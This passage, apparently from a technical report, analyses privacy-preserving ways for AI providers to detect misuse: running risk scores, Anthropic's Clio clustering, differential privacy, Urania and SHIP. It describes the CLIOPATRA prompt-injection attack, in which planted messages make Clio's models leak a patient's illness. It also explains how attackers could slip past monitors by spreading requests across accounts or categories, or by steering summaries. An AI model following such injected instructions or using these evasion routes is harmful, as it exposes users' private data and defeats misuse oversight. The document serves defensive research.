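OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, and Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts". Several accounts can belong to one customer, so this doesn't necessarily mean combining information from different customers' stores, and neither company has explained whether its monitor does that. Many customers would object if it did. For example, a bank that insists on holding its own text is unlikely to want software comparing that text with a competitor's.

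Having each cloud company run its own monitoring divides the evidence further. Amazon runs the EFS monitor for Bedrock customers and Google runs it for Google Cloud customers, and the data stays inside each company's environment. An attacker who used stolen keys from both would leave part of the evidence with each. The companies could exchange alerts or fingerprints of known attack prompts, but only after one of them had noticed something.

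The 30-day rule handles this kind of misuse best, at least where one company holds all the text. Where customers hold the text, the provider would have to connect the accounts using data it keeps itself, such as hashed payment details, network addresses and risk scores.

### Keeping only running scores

A provider can also track an account's risk over time without anyone storing the text of its requests. The provider adds each request's risk score to a running total for the account, then deletes the request. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under its zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so it could presumably do this without changing them.

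Suppose an attacker sends 300 requests through 20 accounts that the provider has linked by a shared payment method. The classifier scores each request 0.2 and flags only requests that reach 0.9, so it flags none of them. But their scores total 300 × 0.2 = 60, while 300 ordinary requests averaging 0.02 would total 6. The provider could catch the group by setting an alert at a total of 30.

The provider could detect the attack only because it linked the accounts. Each account sent 15 requests and had a total of 3, which an ordinary user reaches after 150 requests. If the attacker had paid for each account separately and used different network addresses, the provider would have seen 20 unremarkable accounts.

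The totals also have to expire, because otherwise even harmless users eventually trigger alerts. A harmless user who sends ten requests a day accumulates 0.2 a day and reaches 60 after 300 days. The provider can avoid this by storing a total for each day and deleting those older than 30 days. For a million end users and four categories of misuse, at four bytes per total, the stored totals take up about 480 megabytes, compared with 2.4 terabytes for a month of text.

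An average score would solve the same problem but is easier to manipulate, because extra requests can lower an average but not a total. The attacker could lower the group's average from 0.2 to 0.03 by adding 5,100 ordinary requests, which a script could send in an afternoon. The provider should therefore keep the total, along with the number of requests, because a high total from a few hundred requests is more suspicious than the same total from several thousand.

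Rounding can destroy the signal. The minimum log proposed earlier stores each score in one of four bands to protect privacy. Scores of 0.2 and 0.02 both fall in the lowest band, so the attacker's 300 entries would look the same as anyone else's. The provider therefore has to add each exact score to the total before rounding the score for the log. It also has to adjust the alert level whenever it retrains the classifier. If a new version gives ordinary requests an average score of 0.04 instead of 0.02, harmless users' totals double on average.

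A running total can't show why the scores were high. A licensed security tester, paid by companies to look for weaknesses in their systems, could easily send 300 requests that score 0.2 each and reach the same total of 60. If 50 of the provider's 5,000 customers do such work and one group of accounts belongs to an attacker, only one of the 51 alerts, or about 2%, is a real case.

Comparing each customer's monthly total with its own past totals would remove most of the 50, since a testing firm's total is high every month. It would also help hide an intruder who steals a testing firm's credentials, and it wouldn't help with new customers, who have no history.

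The text of prompts and responses would help an investigator tell a security tester from an attacker. A tester would probably ask about a few systems belonging to a client, and might mention the contract and the agreed limits of the test. An attacker might target one unrelated organisation after another, or ask how to keep a system's owner from noticing. The investigator could also see whether later requests build on the results of earlier ones. These signs are not proof, because an attacker can write a false authorisation into a prompt, but the customer can check whether the contract exists.

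The provider could extract some of this information before deleting the text. For example, while a request is in memory, software could find the network address or web domain of the target system and store a keyed hash of that address or domain. A tester working for one client might produce three hashes in a month, while an operation against 50 organisations would produce at least 50. Attackers could avoid detection by describing their targets without naming them, and the provider would have to decide in advance to record targets.

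Running scores could also make customer-held monitoring cheaper. At about 2,000 tokens for each request and response, an average customer's monthly store contains 120 million tokens, and all 5,000 stores together contain 600 billion. Having a language model reread all of this to look for connections would be expensive. If only 51 groups of accounts have high totals, the monitor could read just their conversations, and the provider could give the customer a specific reason for each search.

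## Summarising conversations instead of storing them

A running total can show that an account's requests look risky, but not what they were about. A short description of each conversation would supply some of that information and take up far less space than the full text. Anthropic launched a system based on this idea, called Clio, in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. A language model describes each conversation in a sentence or two, software groups similar descriptions, and analysts read a label for each group instead of the conversations. But when Anthropic uses the system to look for misuse, it switches off several of the privacy protections, and its staff read some of the conversations.

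### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage of the process. The system starts with a random sample of conversations, such as a million from one week in October 2024. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted overall. It is told to use at most two sentences and to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. A summary of the administrator's request might leave out the server's address but keep the purpose: "The user asked for a script to check whether a server running an outdated service could be taken over remotely."

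Next, an embedding model turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, and a standard method called k-means groups the lists into clusters. K-means starts with a chosen number of central points, k, and assigns each description to the nearest point. It then moves each point to the average of its cluster and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it could help an attacker work out how large a coordinated campaign can grow before it forms its own cluster. Clio embeds the descriptions, not the conversations, so someone who inverted an embedding, as described earlier, would recover at most the description.

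Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so analysts don't see a topic that only one person or one small company discusses. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, names and describes each remaining cluster. It reads 50 descriptions from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, which helps it identify what sets the cluster apart. Finally, another model, the auditor, rates each cluster's description from 1 (could identify a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2.

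Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the first stage. The hypothetical provider's requests and responses average 2,000 tokens, so at the same prices it would pay about $7,400 a day to process all 10 million.

### The 2024 tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, on topics from 20 known categories. Clio matched 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think that Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects made both the test conversations and Clio's descriptions of them worse. People also checked Clio's descriptions of 200 real conversations. They judged 98% of the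 descriptions accurate for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and 93% for the rest. Clio may therefore describe real misuse more accurately than it described the harmful test conversations.

To test privacy, the auditor model rated a sample of 5,000 real conversations and the descriptions made from them. It flagged private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the cluster descriptions. No person checked these ratings. The researchers had tested the auditor separately on 1,237 examples, and it was right on 98% of them. They made the private examples by adding invented details, such as names, addresses and financial information, to harmless cluster descriptions. A later study found that the same kind of auditor did much worse when a description combined someone's age, gender and illness.

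### What changes when Anthropic looks for misuse

| | Research | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic covered | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some API traffic |
| Customers with ZDR | Excluded | Excluded |
| Small clusters | Dropped | Kept |
| Audit of cluster descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results linked to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who may read the conversations | Nobody | A few authorised staff |

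Anthropic has practical reasons for these changes. A gang with ten accounts could fall below the minimum cluster size, and the company can't suspend an account it can't identify. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the trust and safety team read the conversations in it in a secure environment. Clio's role in safety work is therefore to help Anthropic choose which stored conversations to read, and it would be much less useful if Anthropic had deleted them.

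Customers could easily miss this difference. Anthropic promises on its privacy site that Clio "provides no access for Anthropic employees to raw user conversations", but the promise covers only research and aggregate analysis of how people use its products.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts, found in late September 2024, that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic to produce spam. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third, several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases after its staff had investigated, and it doesn't suspend accounts automatically because of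 a cluster.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these campaigns used formats that simple text matching would have missed. The similarity-preserving hashes described earlier might have missed some too.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it didn't know what kind of misuse to expect. In October 2024, it released a model that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on conversations in which the model did so. Before that year's US elections, it had a model pick out conversations about American politics, then used Clio to cluster them. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

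### Finding classifier errors

Clio can also help find a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

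The exceptions were the most useful results because they showed where the classifiers went wrong. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because a CV is full of personal information. They also flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics and harmless programming questions related to security, which could include the administrator's. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an extremely sexual and violent novel.

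This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. On the 200 conversations that people also rated, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, so Claude's ratings are a reasonable guide but can be wrong.

A provider could do most of this work without storing conversations, by computing the description, the concern rating and the classifier score before deleting the text. It would learn, for example, that its classifier flags a lot of CVs, but nobody could read the CVs to check whether the flags were wrong.

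### What Clio misses

Anthropic excludes customers with ZDR from both versions of Clio, so the published results don't show how well this approach works on their traffic. A hospital's conversations, for example, may be harder to describe without revealing something private, and misuse by its staff may look different from misuse on a free chatbot.

Clio also misses rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it won't find "a single example of extreme misuse". K-means assigns every conversation to some cluster, so it may group a lone question about making a nerve agent with chemistry homework, and the cluster's label will describe homework.

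Sampling makes this worse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) covered 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, and another sample from the same week could easily have contained two or eight. The hypothetical provider's harmful requests are rarer still, at 100 in 10 million, so a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three on average, probably unrelated to each other.

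A user can also hide one request among others, because Clio places each conversation in only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its consumer app cover several topics. In the 2024 review, though, descriptions that left out some of a user's requests typically kept the more harmful ones.

### CLIOPATRA: making Clio reveal an illness

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked the research version of Clio. They built their own copy from Anthropic's published instructions and ran it on 1,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, plus an invented medical conversation that gives a patient's age, gender, symptoms and past illness. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out the illness. They repeated the attack for 100 such conversations.

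The attacker plants 49 messages, one fewer than the assumed minimum cluster size of 50. Each message mentions the patient's age, gender and known symptom, so that k-means tends to put it in the same cluster as the real conversation. Each also contains an instruction for Clio's first model to copy part of the message word for word instead of describing it. The copied part contains a second instruction, for the model that describes clusters, to include any medical history it finds. In this technique, called prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text that it is supposed to treat as data.

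If the real conversation joins the 49 planted ones, the cluster reaches the minimum size of 50 and Clio publishes a description that may name the illness. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster. The minimum is supposed to hide individuals, but here it helps the attacker. Because the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations, any illness named in the description must come from the real one.

The table gives the results for four families of models. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone found the right illness for 22% of targets. The last two columns are for a cautious version of the attack, which answers only when it finds an illness in a matching cluster.

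| Models running Clio | Illness found, including guesses | Targets the cautious version answered | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |

The Claude version used Haiku 3 for the short descriptions and Sonnet 4.5 for the clusters. Its 39% includes the attacker's fallback guesses when the clusters revealed nothing, so the improvement over 22% is a fairer measure of the harm. The cautious version may be more worrying, because the attacker knows which answers to trust. The paper's headline figure of up to 65% matches the result for the Qwen version, not the Claude version.

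The attack gets harder as Clio processes more conversations, because there are more clusters the target could be in. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack answered for 26 of 100 targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. All 26 answers in the smallest test and both in the largest were correct, but two answers are too few to show that the attack is always right at that scale.

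Some of the leakage happened before the attack began. Claude 3 Haiku had instructions to leave out personal information, but its descriptions still included the patient's gender in 53% of cases, the illness in 49%, the symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%. Anthropic's figure of 1.5% is much lower partly because most ordinary conversations contain nothing private. Its auditor may also not have counted an illness as private if the person wasn't named.

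The auditor gave no protection. Annamalai and colleagues ran the main attack without it and extracted an illness from 163 clusters across all four families. When they then tested the auditor on those clusters, it flagged none and gave more than half the top privacy rating. Its explanations cited the lack of names in the descriptions and described age and gender as common facts. Using Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every family made no difference.

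A human reviewer might notice a cluster about one patient's medical history, so the researchers made a disguised version in which the cluster description looks like a request for help with a paper on the link between covid-19 and some illness. With Claude models, this version produced answers for 25 targets, compared with 26 for the undisguised one. The researchers checked how often the descriptions still mentioned age, gender or symptoms, but didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything odd.

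In a second experiment, the attack also extracted business secrets, recovering the API key from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations. Those conversations asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it easier to extract. Summaries with a mathematical guarantee, which the next section covers, resisted the original attack better.

### The August 2026 pilot

In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted points out that Anthropic's original privacy analysis missed the possibility of planted conversations. Ted adds that Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason doesn't apply to a pilot Anthropic announced in August 2026.

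Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), designed their own studies. Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 consumer conversations for each group and gave them only the clusters and counts, which it also published. The Stanford group found that in over half the conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, such as legal or financial questions.

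Anthropic's staff checked every cluster description before sharing it. They altered or removed fewer than 5% of clusters in each study, mainly those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. When clusters revealed misuse, the company passed the aggregated data to its safety team.

The pilot also revealed a weakness in the method. Anthropic writes of badly worded questions, "Because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch." The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

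Questions about harm are especially risky. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them unless it can answer "nothing". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate, for instance by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can double in size from one month to the next without any change in behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to find out what each category contains.

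### Could someone attack the real system?

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases specific to that software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

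The audit is good evidence that an outsider can't identify people just by studying the published clusters. But the specialists received finished clusters, so they couldn't plant conversations beforehand. Their failure to identify anyone is therefore no evidence that an attack like CLIOPATRA would fail.

Anthropic judged that attackers could plant conversations, but that doing so would be impractical. They wouldn't know when Anthropic was collecting a sample or what question the researchers were asking. Enough of their conversations would have to be randomly sampled and form a cluster, and the result would have to get past automated and human review.

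Annamalai and colleagues expect that a few people could remain vulnerable even when a system analyses millions of conversations. An attacker can plant more messages to make up for sampling and answer only when the attack has clearly worked. In their test with 100,000 conversations and Claude models, 1,000 planted messages ended up in the same cluster as 9 of the 100 targets. But the model that describes each cluster reads only 50 of its members, and that sample would include the target's description only about one time in 20. Together, these rates mean the attack could succeed for at most about one target in 220.

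Random sampling reduces the danger much further. Suppose the hypothetical provider samples 250,000 of the 70 million requests it receives in a week, or one in 280. An attacker would have to send about 14,000 messages for 49 to reach the sample on average. The actual number would typically vary by about seven either way, so the attacker could no longer conclude that the target was in the cluster just because the cluster appeared. The target's request would have only a one in 280 chance of being in the sample, whatever the attacker did. For published studies like the pilot, Anthropic's judgement therefore seems reasonable.

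This argument is less convincing for other uses of Clio. Annamalai and colleagues also describe an outsider who plants messages while a curious employee reads the resulting clusters. Anthropic's list of threats for the pilot explicitly excludes its internal use of Clio. An employee might know when a sample was due and which questions it would use, and a provider that ran the system on all its traffic would lose the protection of sampling. The planned increase in cluster sizes would force an attacker to plant more messages, probably from more accounts, but it wouldn't stop the models from following the instructions in them.

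The auditor's failure also matters under Anthropic's own standards. The company's August document counts it as a privacy harm if someone can infer that a particular person has a serious medical condition, and the auditor approved descriptions that allowed this inference.

### Keeping only the descriptions

A provider with ZDR customers could use only the first stage of Clio. It would describe each request while the text was in memory, then delete the text and keep the description. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions of 10 million requests would take up about 4 gigabytes a day, compared with 80 gigabytes for the full text. A reviewer who saw the label "cyber misuse, band three of four" would also see from the description that the user wanted to test a server for remote takeover, which would often be enough to settle the easy cases.

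The provider would need its customers' agreement to keep such descriptions. If 1.5% of them contained private information, as in Anthropic's test, the provider would store 150,000 of those a day. The percentage would probably be far higher for a hospital, since nearly half of Haiku's descriptions of medical conversations named the illness.

A dishonest user could also control how their conversation is described. CLIOPATRA works by making the first model copy text the attacker chose, and someone planning a break-in could use the same trick to have their request recorded as a question about recipes. Once the provider had deleted the conversation, nobody could discover that the description was false. The provider should therefore compute the risk score separately from the description and treat a high score with a harmless description as suspicious.

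Describing only flagged requests would be safer. With the two checks described earlier, the provider would keep 186 descriptions a day instead of 10 million, and at the 1.5% rate about three of them would contain private information. The provider could no longer find new kinds of misuse by clustering all its traffic, but its reviewers would still have a description to read for each flag.

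## Counting misuse with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise to results. Unlike the safeguards in Clio that CLIOPATRA defeated, it mathematically guarantees a limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, however many fake accounts an attacker controls. This limit also stops a provider from using the results to identify one person who is misusing the system, but the provider can still use noisy counts to detect a campaign that uses many accounts.

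### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced DP in 2006. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other doesn't. A program is differentially private if it is about equally likely to publish any given result from either dataset. In symbols, a program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets x and x′ and every set of possible results E,

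Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε, or epsilon, limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. Kearns, Roth and colleagues, in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), call e^ε the "risk multiplier". If epsilon is 1 and results published without a person's record would give her a 2% chance of some harm, including her record raises that chance to at most about 5.4%.

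Delta (δ) is an allowance for rare failures of the privacy guarantee. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, a program could publish the full record of one random user out of a million every time it ran and still satisfy the definition, with a delta of one in a million.

Nobody can weaken the differential privacy guarantee by analysing the published results further, even with better software or other data about a person. Embeddings and summaries lack this protection, because a new attack can extract more information from old data.

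### One message, one upload or one person

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each message is a record, the guarantee protects each message separately, and a person who sends many messages gets much less protection. Fifty messages at an epsilon of 1 each give a combined epsilon of up to 50, and a limit of e^50 is too large to be meaningful.

Published systems often protect less than all of one person's data. Google's Urania, described below, protects one conversation. Another Google system, covered in the next section, protects one upload from a device (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). Cheu and colleagues plan to let its users choose a larger unit, such as everything one person does in a week.

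The account is a sensible unit of privacy protection for counts of misuse. An ordinary user with one account gets the full privacy guarantee, while someone running 20 fake accounts counts as 20 people and is easier to notice.

### Noise on the device or at the provider

A provider can compute exact counts and add noise before publishing them, or each user's device can randomise its own answer before sending it, so the provider never has the true answers. The second approach requires less trust in the provider but much more noise.

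Suppose a provider wants to know how many of a million users asked about a certain attack. If each device adds noise to its own answer, with an epsilon of 1, it sends the true yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and the false one otherwise. The provider can correct for the false answers on average, but its estimate will typically be off by about 960 users. If the provider adds noise to the exact total instead, the typical error is 1.4 users.

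Apple studies how people use its products by adding noise to data on their devices before collecting it. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a deployment to hundreds of millions of users. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how Apple applies the method to Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a written description. Apple polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on them, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

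This doesn't work for long texts such as emails, because few people write the same one. Apple therefore generates artificial emails and sends their embeddings to some devices. Each device compares them with embeddings of a few recent real emails and reports, with noise, which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails the devices choose most often, and the real emails never leave the devices.

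Only users who agree to share analytics take part. Apple's privacy statement of September 2026 says the data may cover trends in the content its AI features process. For requests sent to its servers, Apple may also record the approximate size of the request and response, the features used and the time taken, without linking this information to an account.

Apple uses this method to improve its products, and it suits that purpose better than finding misuse. Someone planning a break-in could decline to share analytics, and a campaign of 20 accounts is far below Apple's threshold of hundreds. A provider that already screens prompts on its own servers can add noise to the totals instead. It then has to delete the exact totals, and outsiders have to trust that it did.

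### Repeated releases

Each release weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so if a provider publishes weekly counts with an epsilon of 1, the total for someone who appears in them every week reaches 52 after a year. To keep the year's total at 1, the provider would need to add 52 times as much noise each week.

With a more careful calculation, the total epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, but delta is slightly larger. Daily releases with an epsilon of 0.01 add up to 3.65 over a year. A formula in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of their paper, gives about 2, with an added delta of one in a million. This helps only when each release has a small epsilon. An epsilon of 0.01 requires 100 times as much noise as an epsilon of 1, which would hide most campaigns.

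The provider can instead promise to protect only what an account does in any one week. It can then publish every week with the same modest noise, but somebody who compares a year of releases could learn about a user who did the same thing every week. A provider that makes this choice should state the period along with the epsilon, since an epsilon of 1 could cover one week of an account's activity or all of it.

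### Why a lone misuser stays hidden

The definition leads directly to a limit on detection. Suppose an investigator reads the published counts and accuses a particular person whenever they meet some condition. Let E be the set of results that meet it, and let a be the probability of accusing the person when her misuse isn't in the data. By the definition, the probability of accusing her when it is in the data is at most

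e^ε × a + δ

With an epsilon of 1, a negligible delta and a false accusation rate of 1%, an investigator using differentially private counts would catch a real misuser at most about 2.7% of the time.

If 100 of a million users are misusing the model, an investigator who applies such a test to each user will accuse about 10,000 innocent people and catch fewer than three of the 100. No other test with the same false accusation rate would do better, because the limit holds for every possible condition.

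| Epsilon | Risk multiplier | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% |

At an epsilon of 5, the formula gives more than 100%, so the table uses a similar limit, derived by applying the definition to the chance of no accusation. A provider can make individuals detectable by choosing a large epsilon, but then the guarantee no longer protects innocent people either, because the same limit applies to administrators and intruders.

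The limit applies only to what someone can learn from the noisy results. A provider that also keeps classifier scores for each account can still act on them. But differential privacy doesn't protect those scores, and a court or a thief could obtain them.

### Finding a campaign in noisy counts

Suppose the hypothetical provider lists 10,000 narrow categories of misuse, such as "taking over servers that run an old file-sharing service". Each week, it counts the accounts that its classifiers placed in each category, adds noise and publishes all 10,000 results. It counts each account in at most one category.

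The noise comes from the Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose density at a distance d from zero is ½e^(−d). Adding or removing one account moves one count by 1, which changes the probability density of any published value by a factor of at most e. The release therefore has an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0. Its epsilon is not the sum of the epsilons of the 10,000 counts, because each account can affect only one of them.

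The noise exceeds a level t with probability ½e^(−t). At an alert level of 13.1, that probability is about one in a million for each category, so the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 empty categories is about 1%. A campaign triggers an alert if its size plus the noise exceeds 13.1.

| Accounts in the campaign | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 360,000 |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 13 | 45% |
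| 15 | 93% |
| 20 | 99.95% |

The provider has to publish the empty categories too. If it published only categories with at least one account, the appearance of a category would reveal that somebody was in it.

These figures assume that the categories are normally empty, which requires an accurate classifier. With only the first check described earlier, the provider gets 10,000 false flags a day, or an average of seven per category each week, so it would need a higher alert level. With both checks, it gets about 700 a week, and most categories would usually be empty. In a broad category that normally contains 5,000 accounts, ordinary variation of about 70 accounts a week would hide a campaign of 20 accounts even without added noise.

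An attacker can avoid an alert by sending a thousand requests through one account, since the counts are of accounts, not requests. Spreading 20 accounts over ten categories would also avoid one. And a prankster with 20 accounts could trigger a false alarm, so the provider shouldn't take drastic action based on a count alone.

An alert doesn't identify the accounts, so the provider needs its log of classifier labels to find them. If it has that log, it could have counted them exactly. The noisy counts are more useful for sharing with people who shouldn't see the log, such as regulators, researchers or other AI companies.

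Counts could also help detect an attacker who splits an operation among keys stolen from 20 companies, each of which keeps its own prompts and responses. If the companies' monitors used the same list of categories and sent their counts to one trusted party, that party could add them up, add noise once to the totals and almost certainly detect the operation. The provider could then ask every customer to search its own records for that category.

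If each of the 5,000 customers added its own noise before sending its counts, the noise in each total would typically be about 100, far too much to detect 20 accounts. Somebody therefore has to handle the exact counts briefly, unless the customers use cryptography or special hardware to combine them.

### Accounts that touch many categories

People use a single account for more than one thing. If an account can add to ten categories, removing it can change ten counts, so the provider needs ten times the noise for the same epsilon.

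| Categories per account | Laplace noise scale | Alert level | Campaign size for 99.95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.1 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 131 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,310 | 2,000 |

Normally distributed noise works better when each account touches many categories, because the noise needs to grow only with the square root of the number of categories. With 100 categories per account and a delta of one in a million, a campaign of about 430 accounts, rather than 2,000, would be detected at the same rate, though that is still a very large campaign.

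A provider looking for small campaigns should count each account once, in its most serious category. If it chose a category at random, an attacker with 20 accounts could add nine harmless topics to each and reduce the campaign's expected count from 20 to two.

The provider should also set the maximum number of categories before examining the data. Cheu and colleagues show that basing this maximum on the exact data can leak information. In their example, an attacker plants 99 records so that the chosen maximum depends on whether the one remaining person contributed to an embarrassing category.

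A fixed list can't include misuse nobody has thought of. To discover new categories, a program can let a model suggest labels for each conversation and publish only the labels whose noisy count passes a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that a label from a single person almost never passes. With normally distributed noise, an epsilon of about 1 and a delta of about one in a million, the threshold is roughly 26 accounts. A new kind of campaign therefore has to involve about twice as many accounts to be found as one in a prepared category.

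### Urania: summaries with a guarantee

Counts may show that something is happening but not what it is. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to produce descriptions like Clio's with a DP guarantee. The system describes and clusters conversations much as Clio does, but it uses a noisy version of k-means that publishes only the cluster centres, and adds noise to each cluster's size before deciding whether to drop the cluster.

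A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing the conversations or their summaries. Instructions hidden in a conversation can therefore change at most that conversation's five keywords. Unlike Clio's protections, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any model working as intended.

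Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the share of the copy's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total below is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
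| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The keywords reduce coverage somewhat even without noise, but the noise reduces it far more. Between the weakest and strongest privacy settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even an epsilon of 5 is a weak guarantee for one conversation, and at that level the system lost more than nine-tenths of the topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering may systematically exclude certain types of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Rare misuse is an obvious candidate.

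Language model judges chose Urania's summaries over the Clio copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their summaries separately. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy's summary was "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", from which an investigator would learn nothing.

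The privacy tests are more encouraging, though the attack was too simple to reveal much about either system. Liu and colleagues tried to tell from the summaries whether a dataset included one sensitive medical conversation. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania.

Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania against CLIOPATRA, using the list of possible illnesses as its keywords. With an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident answers were correct, depending on the model family, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes made Urania name an illness that nobody in the cluster had. With an epsilon of 50, between 58% and 100% of the confident answers were correct.

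An epsilon of 25 allows a risk multiplier of about 72 billion, so the proof gives no useful protection. The noise happened to stop this attack, but a better one might succeed. Anyone configuring Urania has to accept either a weak guarantee or summaries that leave out most topics.

### SHIP: answering questions from an artificial table

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that gets more useful results by starting with the analyst's questions. A model uses these questions to select relevant attributes of a conversation, such as the user's purpose and the topic. For each attribute, the system builds three levels of categories, such as "text editing", then "proofreading and correction", then "punctuation correction". It takes some categories from the data using a noisy threshold, and another model suggests plausible ones that the threshold may have removed.

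SHIP then classifies every conversation and publishes an artificial table. Combinations of categories appear in it about as often as in the real data, but its rows don't describe real conversations. Analysts can query the table any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

Chen and colleagues asked 300 factual questions about WildChat and 300 about SynChat, a set of artificial conversations they generated from known categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The two simpler systems use a single level of categories, either found in the data or fixed beforehand.

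| System | WildChat, epsilon 1 | WildChat, epsilon 10 | SynChat, epsilon 1 | SynChat, epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6.0% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Fixed categories | 35.0% | 38.7% | 18.7% | 16.3% |
| Categories found in the data | 45.3% | 45.3% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 58.7% | 71.3% | 67.0% |

SHIP did slightly worse with the weaker guarantee, which suggests that chance differences between runs, such as which categories the models proposed, mattered more than the noise. The comparison also favours SHIP, since Urania wasn't designed for such questions and the reference answers use three levels of categories, as SHIP does. Chen and colleagues left out systems without a DP guarantee, so their results don't show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy.

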